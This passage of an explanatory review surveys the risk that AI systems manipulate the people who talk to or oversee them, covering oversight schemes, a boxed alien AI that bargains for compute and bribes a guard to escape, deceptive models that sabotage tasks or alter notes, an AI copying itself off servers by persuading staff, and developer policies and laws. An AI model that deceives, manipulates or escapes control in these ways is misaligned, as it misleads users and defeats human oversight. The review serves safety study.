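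William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* examines this part of Christiano's approach, now known as low-bandwidth oversight. Each person sees much less of the task than in high-bandwidth oversight, so the group loses abilities that people can use only on a whole problem. For example, a translator often understands a sentence without being able to explain how, so the translation gets worse if nobody may read the whole sentence. Christiano expects that if the task is divided enough, the group might know no French at all and be able to recommend only a dictionary. He proposes accepting these losses if the group can still solve hard problems by combining simple steps, but whether it can is unknown.

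Wei Dai, a computer engineer who suggested the translation example, thinks something more important might also be lost this way, namely people's sense of what it means to be helpful and to leave the user in control. The scheme depends on this sense. If people also apply it to a whole situation and cannot put it into rules, overseers who see only fragments may be unable to use it.

A group can also go wrong when every member is cooperative. Christiano describes a group that first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they could produce a system that pursues a fixed account of the user's wishes even when the user objects. An attacker might also split a harmful calculation into thousands of harmless-looking pieces, so that the person receives a harmful answer even though no overseer has been corrupted.

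### Inputs on which people's judgement fails

Dai has raised an objection that applies to nearly every design relying on human judgement. Machine-learning systems often fail on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has chosen or slightly altered to cause a mistake. An image classifier might mistake a bus for an ostrich after changes that a person can't see. Dai argues that human values probably have the same weakness. He suspects that people's judgement is reliable only in a small range of situations, roughly the familiar ones, and often fails outside it.

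If so, even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could corrupt its users. While trying to find out what they most want, it might in effect search for things they would wrongly approve of. It might produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong, or give people new powers faster than they can learn to use them well.

A hostile AI could also easily measure whether its manipulation has worked, by checking whether the person now accepts a certain value or behaves as it wants, and learn from its attempts. A trusted AI that defends the person, for example by filtering messages, has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. The person could instead refuse all outside messages, but would then miss arguments that might have improved their values.

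Other researchers mostly accept that such inputs exist, but disagree about what this implies. One reply is that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Someone whose theory of society requires mass killing may stop because the killing feels wrong, and someone with a strong impulse may think before acting on it. Dai agrees that these checks often work against human manipulators. But he points out that intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as they do in cults, and he doubts the checks would withstand a much stronger persuader.

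Another reply is that the objection makes no sense, because a person's values are the standard for judging what is good for them and so cannot be mistaken. On this view, if people can recognise the bad cases, their fuller values are sound after all, and if they can't, no safeguard could help. But people may recognise a mistake later or with someone else's help. The engineer who fell in love with Charlotte, for example, saw his mistake only afterwards.

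A third suggestion is to have the AI follow what people would want if they could think for longer, in safe conditions and with experiences they had chosen for themselves. Such an AI could ignore a user whose values someone had corrupted. But it would also have to resist that user's attempts to change its goals, so the user would lose control over it. If the AI was wrong about what the user would want after thinking for longer, the user could no longer correct it.

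The experiments on persuasion and moral judgement support the weaker part of Dai's claim, that some inputs change people in ways they would not have chosen. They do not show the stronger part, that people judge reliably only in a small range of situations. Most dice players resisted the advice to claim a six, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot did not lead people to judge serious wrongs acceptable.

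### A message from another civilisation

Astronomers have considered a version of this problem where nobody can redesign the sender. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, ask whether people could make a message from an alien civilisation safe before reading it. Some researchers had suggested analysing such messages on isolated computers.

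A short text or simple picture could be printed and studied on paper, where a computer virus could not run. It might still harm people through its meaning, for instance by threatening to destroy the Sun or by demoralising a whole culture. A longer message would probably need a computer. It might be compressed, and the instructions for unpacking it would be a program. Even typesetting software for mathematics can run any program, so a file that looks like a page of equations could also contain one.

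In Hippke and Learned's main example, the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions about a galactic library. A government runs it on a computer on the Moon, surrounded by remote-controlled bombs. The AI offers researchers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The trade seems reasonable, but there is then no obvious point at which to stop trading. The AI might also privately offer a guard the cure his daughter needs. The researchers go home with their own feelings about what they have heard, news leaks out, and some of the public may come to see the AI as a saviour and demand its release.

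Hippke and Learned conclude that any non-zero chance of escape in each period makes escape certain in the long run. This need not be true if the chance keeps shrinking, or if a government destroys the computer after a fixed time. For example, if the chance were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total could never exceed 2%. Hippke and Learned also say research has shown that even well-designed boxes are useless, and their sources include the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. That paper reached a weaker conclusion, that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI.

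Hippke and Learned's central claim is that nobody can inspect a complex message and be sure it is harmless, which is more modest than their title suggests. It follows that people who will accept no risk at all should destroy such a message unread. Hippke and Learned themselves "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, though they do not calculate either.

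Unlike a chatbot, a printed alien message could not react to its reader, which would put it at a disadvantage as a persuader. The aliens who wrote it would have had to guess what might influence human beings, perhaps without knowing that any existed, and could not try again after seeing the response. The AI on the Moon could learn about its readers from the first question they asked. Printing a message and refusing to run any program in it would therefore prevent two-way influence, but the researchers would have to give up the galactic library.

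## Precautions for people and organisations

Most people who talk to an AI cannot put it in a sealed room or choose how to reward it, but they can choose how often they talk to it, what they tell it and how far they act on its replies. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer advice on these choices, and each addresses a different danger.

### Three proposals

A 2025 forum post advises people to use chatbots and other text-based AI as little as they can. The author thinks commercial chatbots can already drive an unknown share of users into psychosis, and expects that a misaligned AI would deliberately try to cause psychosis in researchers who might shut it down. The author also believes that the longer people argue with someone, the more influence they gain over that person, and gives the example of grandparents who had publicly promised not to buy a timeshare (a share in a holiday home)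 but gave in after a few hours alone with a salesman.

People who follow this advice give up most of what chatbots are good for. A commenter also objected that a deliberate attack on researchers requires fairly narrow circumstances, because the AI would have to be capable enough to choose such a plan but unable to harm its victims except by chatting with them. Accidental harm is better documented, but mostly in long personal conversations, so it gives people little reason to stop using chatbots for practical tasks such as help with spreadsheets.

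Alice Blair's *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* (2025) is for people who want to keep the benefits of language models. She worries that an AI could produce entertaining videos faster than a person can watch them and learn from each reaction what keeps that person watching. She also worries that people who do much of their thinking with a language model may accept a long chain of reasoning after checking only some of the steps. A deceptive model could do certain tasks badly on purpose so that the user concentrates on others, or alter small details in the notes it keeps for the user.

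Blair tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini-high could fool her. After some prompting, it wrote misleading arguments about theoretical machine learning. She could not find the flaw in them, even though she knew there was one and had a hint about which step contained it. The model could not fool her in areas she knew very well. This was one person's informal test of an older model, and newer models would probably fool her in more areas. She thought it unlikely that models of the time were secretly doing this to users. She suggests five precautions and gives a weakness for each.

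| Precaution | Weakness |
|---|---|
| For simple tasks, talk to a small, trusted model first | Small models are not secure, and merely lack a tendency to deceive strategically |
| Predict how the conversation might change your mind, and examine any other change with extra care | The AI can steer you among the changes you predicted, and a capable enough one could break your commitment |
| Prefer actions that are cheap to reverse | You may do nothing when the best choice is irreversible |
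| Ask for detailed reasons, backed by predictions | The AI can mislead you about the options you reject, because you never see how they would have turned out |
| Consult several equally capable models from different developers | They may all mislead you in the same way, or you may believe whichever is most convincing |

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a list from 2026, is mainly for AI developers. It assumes a mildly superhuman AI that wants to copy itself off the company's servers. Such an AI could break through the computer security or persuade an employee to help. Companies already work hard on security, partly because it also keeps thieves out, but according to the list, they have paid too little attention to persuasion.

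The main recommendation is that only a few employees, called "model whisperers", should talk to a newly trained model. Whisperers would not be allowed to write code for the company's systems, change anyone's access or ever move to another job at the company. The company would select people with good psychological health and low neuroticism, and would prefer those with little information about themselves online. It would reassess them every few months. A whisperer who tried to bring other people into the conversations, or to get access to the model's internals, would lose the position within 24 hours.

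These rules would slow development, because the engineers who built a model could not talk to it until the checks were complete. They would also protect the company better than they would protect the whisperers. A whisperer who can't change the infrastructure can't release the AI, but the AI can still change what the whisperer believes.

The list is based on the assumptions that manipulation is gradual, that neither people nor software can easily detect it, and that it does not spread from person to person. The spiral personas give some reason to doubt the last assumption. Users who posted seeds did not need to be persuasive, because other people's chatbots did the persuading. Similarly, a whisperer's report might influence employees who had never talked to the model.

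### How much evidence supports each measure

The proposals overlap, so this table groups their measures by what they change. "Argument alone" means that the proposals give reasons for a measure but no test of it, and that none of the experiments described earlier tested it directly.

| What changes | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency of contact | Less than one message every four minutes, and an hour's break after an hour | Indirect, from chat logs |
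| Memory between conversations | The AI keeps no record of whom it talked to | Indirect, from chat logs |
| Form of the output | A weaker model rephrases every reply | Argument alone, though an experiment supports limits on length and speed |
| Time before acting | The person waits before making a decision | Indirect, from follow-up measurements |
| Company | A second person approves every reply | Argument alone |
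| Prior commitments | The person lists acceptable changes of mind in advance | Argument alone, with anecdotes against it |

**Length and frequency.** In the chat logs, distortion tended to grow as conversations went on. This does not prove that shorter conversations would have helped, because people who are becoming deluded may want to talk for longer. Less contact isn't always safer, since quiz takers who dealt repeatedly with a lying adviser learned to discount its advice. The limit in the list seems too loose. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot that set out to instil a falsehood and could invent claims would need twelve replies, or about 48 minutes at one reply every four minutes.

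**Memory.** Turning off memory is a sensible precaution for an ordinary user, although they will have to explain long projects again in each chat. A new chat then starts without the chatbot's own earlier statements, which seemed to sustain delusional talk more than anything the user wrote. A commenter on the 2025 post asked how an AI that forgets every conversation could influence anyone across several. One answer is that the person remembers, and can paste old text into a new chat. A capable AI might also recognise someone by their writing style, so the list suggests having a weaker model paraphrase the user's messages too.

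Blair doubts that rephrasing an AI's replies would stop a determined system. A paraphrase accurate enough to keep the useful information also keeps the harmful content. A model might also hide a signal in the meaning of its text instead of the exact words, and that signal would survive paraphrasing. Rephrasing should work best against a charming manner. But the number of factual claims explained most of AI's advantage over human persuaders, so a short summary, which repeats fewer claims, would probably protect the reader better than a full-length paraphrase.

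The list also suggests starting with text alone, then introducing images, audio and video in that order. Another option is to let the AI send only code, mathematical proofs and scientific text. Software can check a formal proof, but a scientific article can still persuade its reader of something false. Code can attack a computer, as in the malicious change that an AI agent tried to get past a software maintainer. Allowing only code therefore reduces one of the two dangers in the list but leaves the danger of an attack on the computer.

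**Time before acting.** Waiting before acting could give people a chance to reconsider, as Blair's preference for reversible actions does. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in people's priorities had disappeared by the end of another short task, and most of the effect of the political conversations had faded some months later. Someone who waits a week before resigning may therefore be less influenced by the chatbot when they decide, provided they don't spend the week discussing the decision with it. A participant in another forum discussion similarly did not want to read conclusions that people reported immediately after using a language model, though they were happy for people to learn the rough outline of a subject from one.

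The list recommends that whisperers work in pairs with very different backgrounds. They could not talk to each other directly, and one would approve each of the AI's replies before the other saw it. The person approving the replies would also read all of them, so the AI might influence both people. Someone who has read none of the conversation can judge more independently, but has to rely on their colleague's account of it. A warning from this person would also help only if the colleague listened. Eugene Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, so an organisation would do better to give the second person authority to end the conversation.

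**Prior commitments.** The grandparents bought the timeshare despite their promise, and some gatekeepers who intended to keep the AI in its box released it. These anecdotes do not show how often such commitments hold. Blair wrote that she would become suspicious of models at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. A commenter asked why she would leave that decision to a future self whom stronger models might already have influenced. She replied that she had to balance usefulness against the risk of being fooled. When someone else urged her to review her position, she set a reminder for three months later. A reminder helps only if her judgement is still sound by then, so it would be safer to let another person decide when she should stop.

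### Whether a trusted AI could filter the messages

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have argued about a more ambitious precaution, in which a person's own AI examines messages before the person reads them. Christiano had written a story in which most people never encounter manipulative messages from AI. Dai asked how people could avoid such messages without blocking everyone except trusted humans and AIs.

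Christiano answered that people can ignore strangers and that an attacker usually cannot force them to read anything. Those who wanted his attention might have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attack would be costly for them even if he discovered it only afterwards. His AI would tell him a message's likely effect before he decided whether to read it. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it was not especially hard in principle, although civilisation might still fail to cope with it.

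His main argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker might write a thousand messages and send the one most likely to make him do something foolish. To choose it, the attacker has to predict his reaction, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. This defence requires a trustworthy AI that is as capable as the attacker's, so it doesn't help someone whose only advanced AI is the one they suspect of manipulating them.

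Dai raised a harder case, in which the attack looks like an ordinary conversation. Someone might tell their AI to discuss ethics with Christiano for months, until he adopts some doctrine and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI could limit itself to remarks that a sincere person might make. If the doctrine contained a philosophical error, neither Christiano nor his own AI might notice, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth.

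Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose a sincere acquaintance's remarks are equally likely to favour either side of a question. An attacker thinks of four remarks each time and sends one that favours their side, which they can do 15 times out of 16. Five favourable remarks in a row would happen 3% of the time with the acquaintance and 72% of the time with the attacker, so a defender who saw five should be suspicious. But if the attacker's side is right, and 90% of the acquaintance's remarks would favour it, five in a row would happen 59% of the time without any manipulation, and the defender could hardly tell the attacker from the acquaintance.

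Christiano accepts that the defender cannot see the remarks the attacker considered and discarded. He thinks this matters only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and he and his AI do not. He adds that an AI need not act directly on its user's current belief, but could treat it as evidence of what the user would conclude under ideal conditions. The AI could give that belief less weight if it knew somebody had tried to influence the user. If it knew everything the attacker knew, the attacker could not predictably push its estimate of the user's ideal conclusion in any direction. This would protect the AI's decisions, but the user would still hold the belief the attacker had given them. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can define the ideal conditions.

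### How to notice that a colleague has changed

Dai also considered how a filter might recognise that an attacker had changed somebody. It could model what the real Dai would say and treat anything else as a warning sign. But people also change their minds for good reasons. Dai's own AI might warn him that if he told Christiano about a new idea, Christiano's AI would trust him less. If people kept such ideas to themselves, moral progress would depend on what the filters' models predicted people would think. Anyone who suggested improving the filter might also look like an attacker trying to weaken it.

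Christiano would rather have the AI judge the effects of a message than guess whether an attacker has altered the person who sent it. He also hopes people can postpone difficult moral debates until the most dangerous period of AI development is over. That depends on whether they would stop arguing online in the meantime, which concerns him more than whether they could trust one another again afterwards.

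A company has an easier task, because it can compare employees with how they were before they talked to the AI. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes checking whisperers' psychological health and their commitment to the company's mission, perhaps every three months. When whisperers left, the company would ask how favourably they saw AI and how loyal they felt to humanity. These checks might reveal a large change of outlook, but they could easily miss a whisperer who remained loyal and healthy and now wrongly believed that the model was safe to release.

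### What developers test for

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the few published rules that deal specifically with a model's ability to change people. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in conversations about certain high-stakes matters, and this could reasonably lead to harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

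If a model reached this level, Google would have to develop safeguards and write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would have to approve the safety case before Google released the model. That body could consider whether other companies already offered equally capable models with weaker safeguards. A commentary on the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

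The wording could cover a model that changes people slowly, but not a slow change in one user, because the expected harm has to be severe in scale. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to manipulate others. A separate part, on models that might undermine human control, covers some uses inside the company. But the safeguards against manipulation are mandatory only for external release, so the company does not have to apply them for the employees who talk to a model first, whom the whisperer proposal would restrict most tightly.

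Google's published research would also be unlikely to detect slow change. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues alongside the threshold as a way to understand manipulation and develop better safeguards, but that study covered only a single session. To detect gradual change, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who used the AI less.

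Google tested its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, for harmful manipulation before announcing it. The blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a summary in which the company could not rule out that the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight. The summary does not mention manipulation, which suggests Google was less worried about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on manipulation, including tests by outsiders, but its chapter on how well the safeguards against misuse work covers only cyberattacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.

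A threshold for what a model can do is also a poor guide to what it will do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers didn't need tricks to get around its safeguards. Google has since replaced that model, and the test covered only persuasion that a user had asked for. But a company can have a formal policy on manipulation and still release a model that readily attempts it.

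OpenAI took the opposite approach. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. These measures are suited to finding someone who runs a propaganda campaign from several accounts, but are less likely to detect a chatbot that gradually changes its user. OpenAI's separate work on mental health may detect some of the worst of these cases.

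People may also change gradually without being manipulated. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that measuring when people rely too much on language models should be a central task for researchers. One danger it describes is deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. Someone who has stopped checking an AI's reasoning is also easier to mislead, so measuring overreliance might show who is at risk before an AI takes advantage of them.

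### What the laws cover

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect. The ban covers only techniques that noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, such harm may accumulate over time, so a slow change in one user could qualify if it led to a decision and not only to a changed belief. Proving that a chatbot caused the decision would also be difficult, as the debate about the delusional chat logs shows.

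California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law may help in a crisis, but if an adult gradually becomes deluded without mentioning suicide, only the disclosure requirement would apply. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

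China's rules on humanlike chatbots address dependence more directly. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if someone showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. It also called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Monitoring could reveal a slow change in a user, which the reminder would miss if the person had many short conversations. But it requires companies to analyse people's most private conversations, and a record of when a user is most vulnerable would help anyone who wanted to manipulate that person.

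### The case against strict avoidance

A commenter on Blair's post recommended never talking to a language model. The commenter did not defend this view there, but wanted people to remember that abstaining was an option. Blair replied that anyone so cautious should also avoid people who use these models, since they might pass on the models' output. The commenter already avoided such people to some extent, but thought that persuading others to be careful was worth the added risk.

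For most people, the known dangers are too small to justify giving up a useful tool. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about one in 1,400. If everyone stopped using ChatGPT, roughly 1,400 people would lose its help for each person with possible symptoms, and that person might not benefit from stopping. It makes more sense to advise caution to people who have had psychosis or mania, are isolated, or notice that a chatbot has become their main source of support. However, this estimate comes from a flawed system and is weak evidence about the risk from an AI with the goal of changing its users.

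Blair continued to use language models because they help her do more research on AI safety. She described this as a bet she might lose. The bet is more reasonable when she can check the model's work, as she could in the areas of machine learning she knew well.

Researchers also need to talk to risky systems to find out what those systems do. A researcher who worked on the Alignment Research Center's early tests for dangerous abilities in new models argued that underestimating a model is a much larger risk than an accident during testing. That argument was about AI takeover, but it also applies to manipulation. Companies can reduce researchers' exposure by starting with automated tests and weaker AI systems, as *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* recommends. Those tests can't measure how a conversation affects people, so if no researcher or volunteer talks to the model before its release,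 any effects will first be discovered among its customers.
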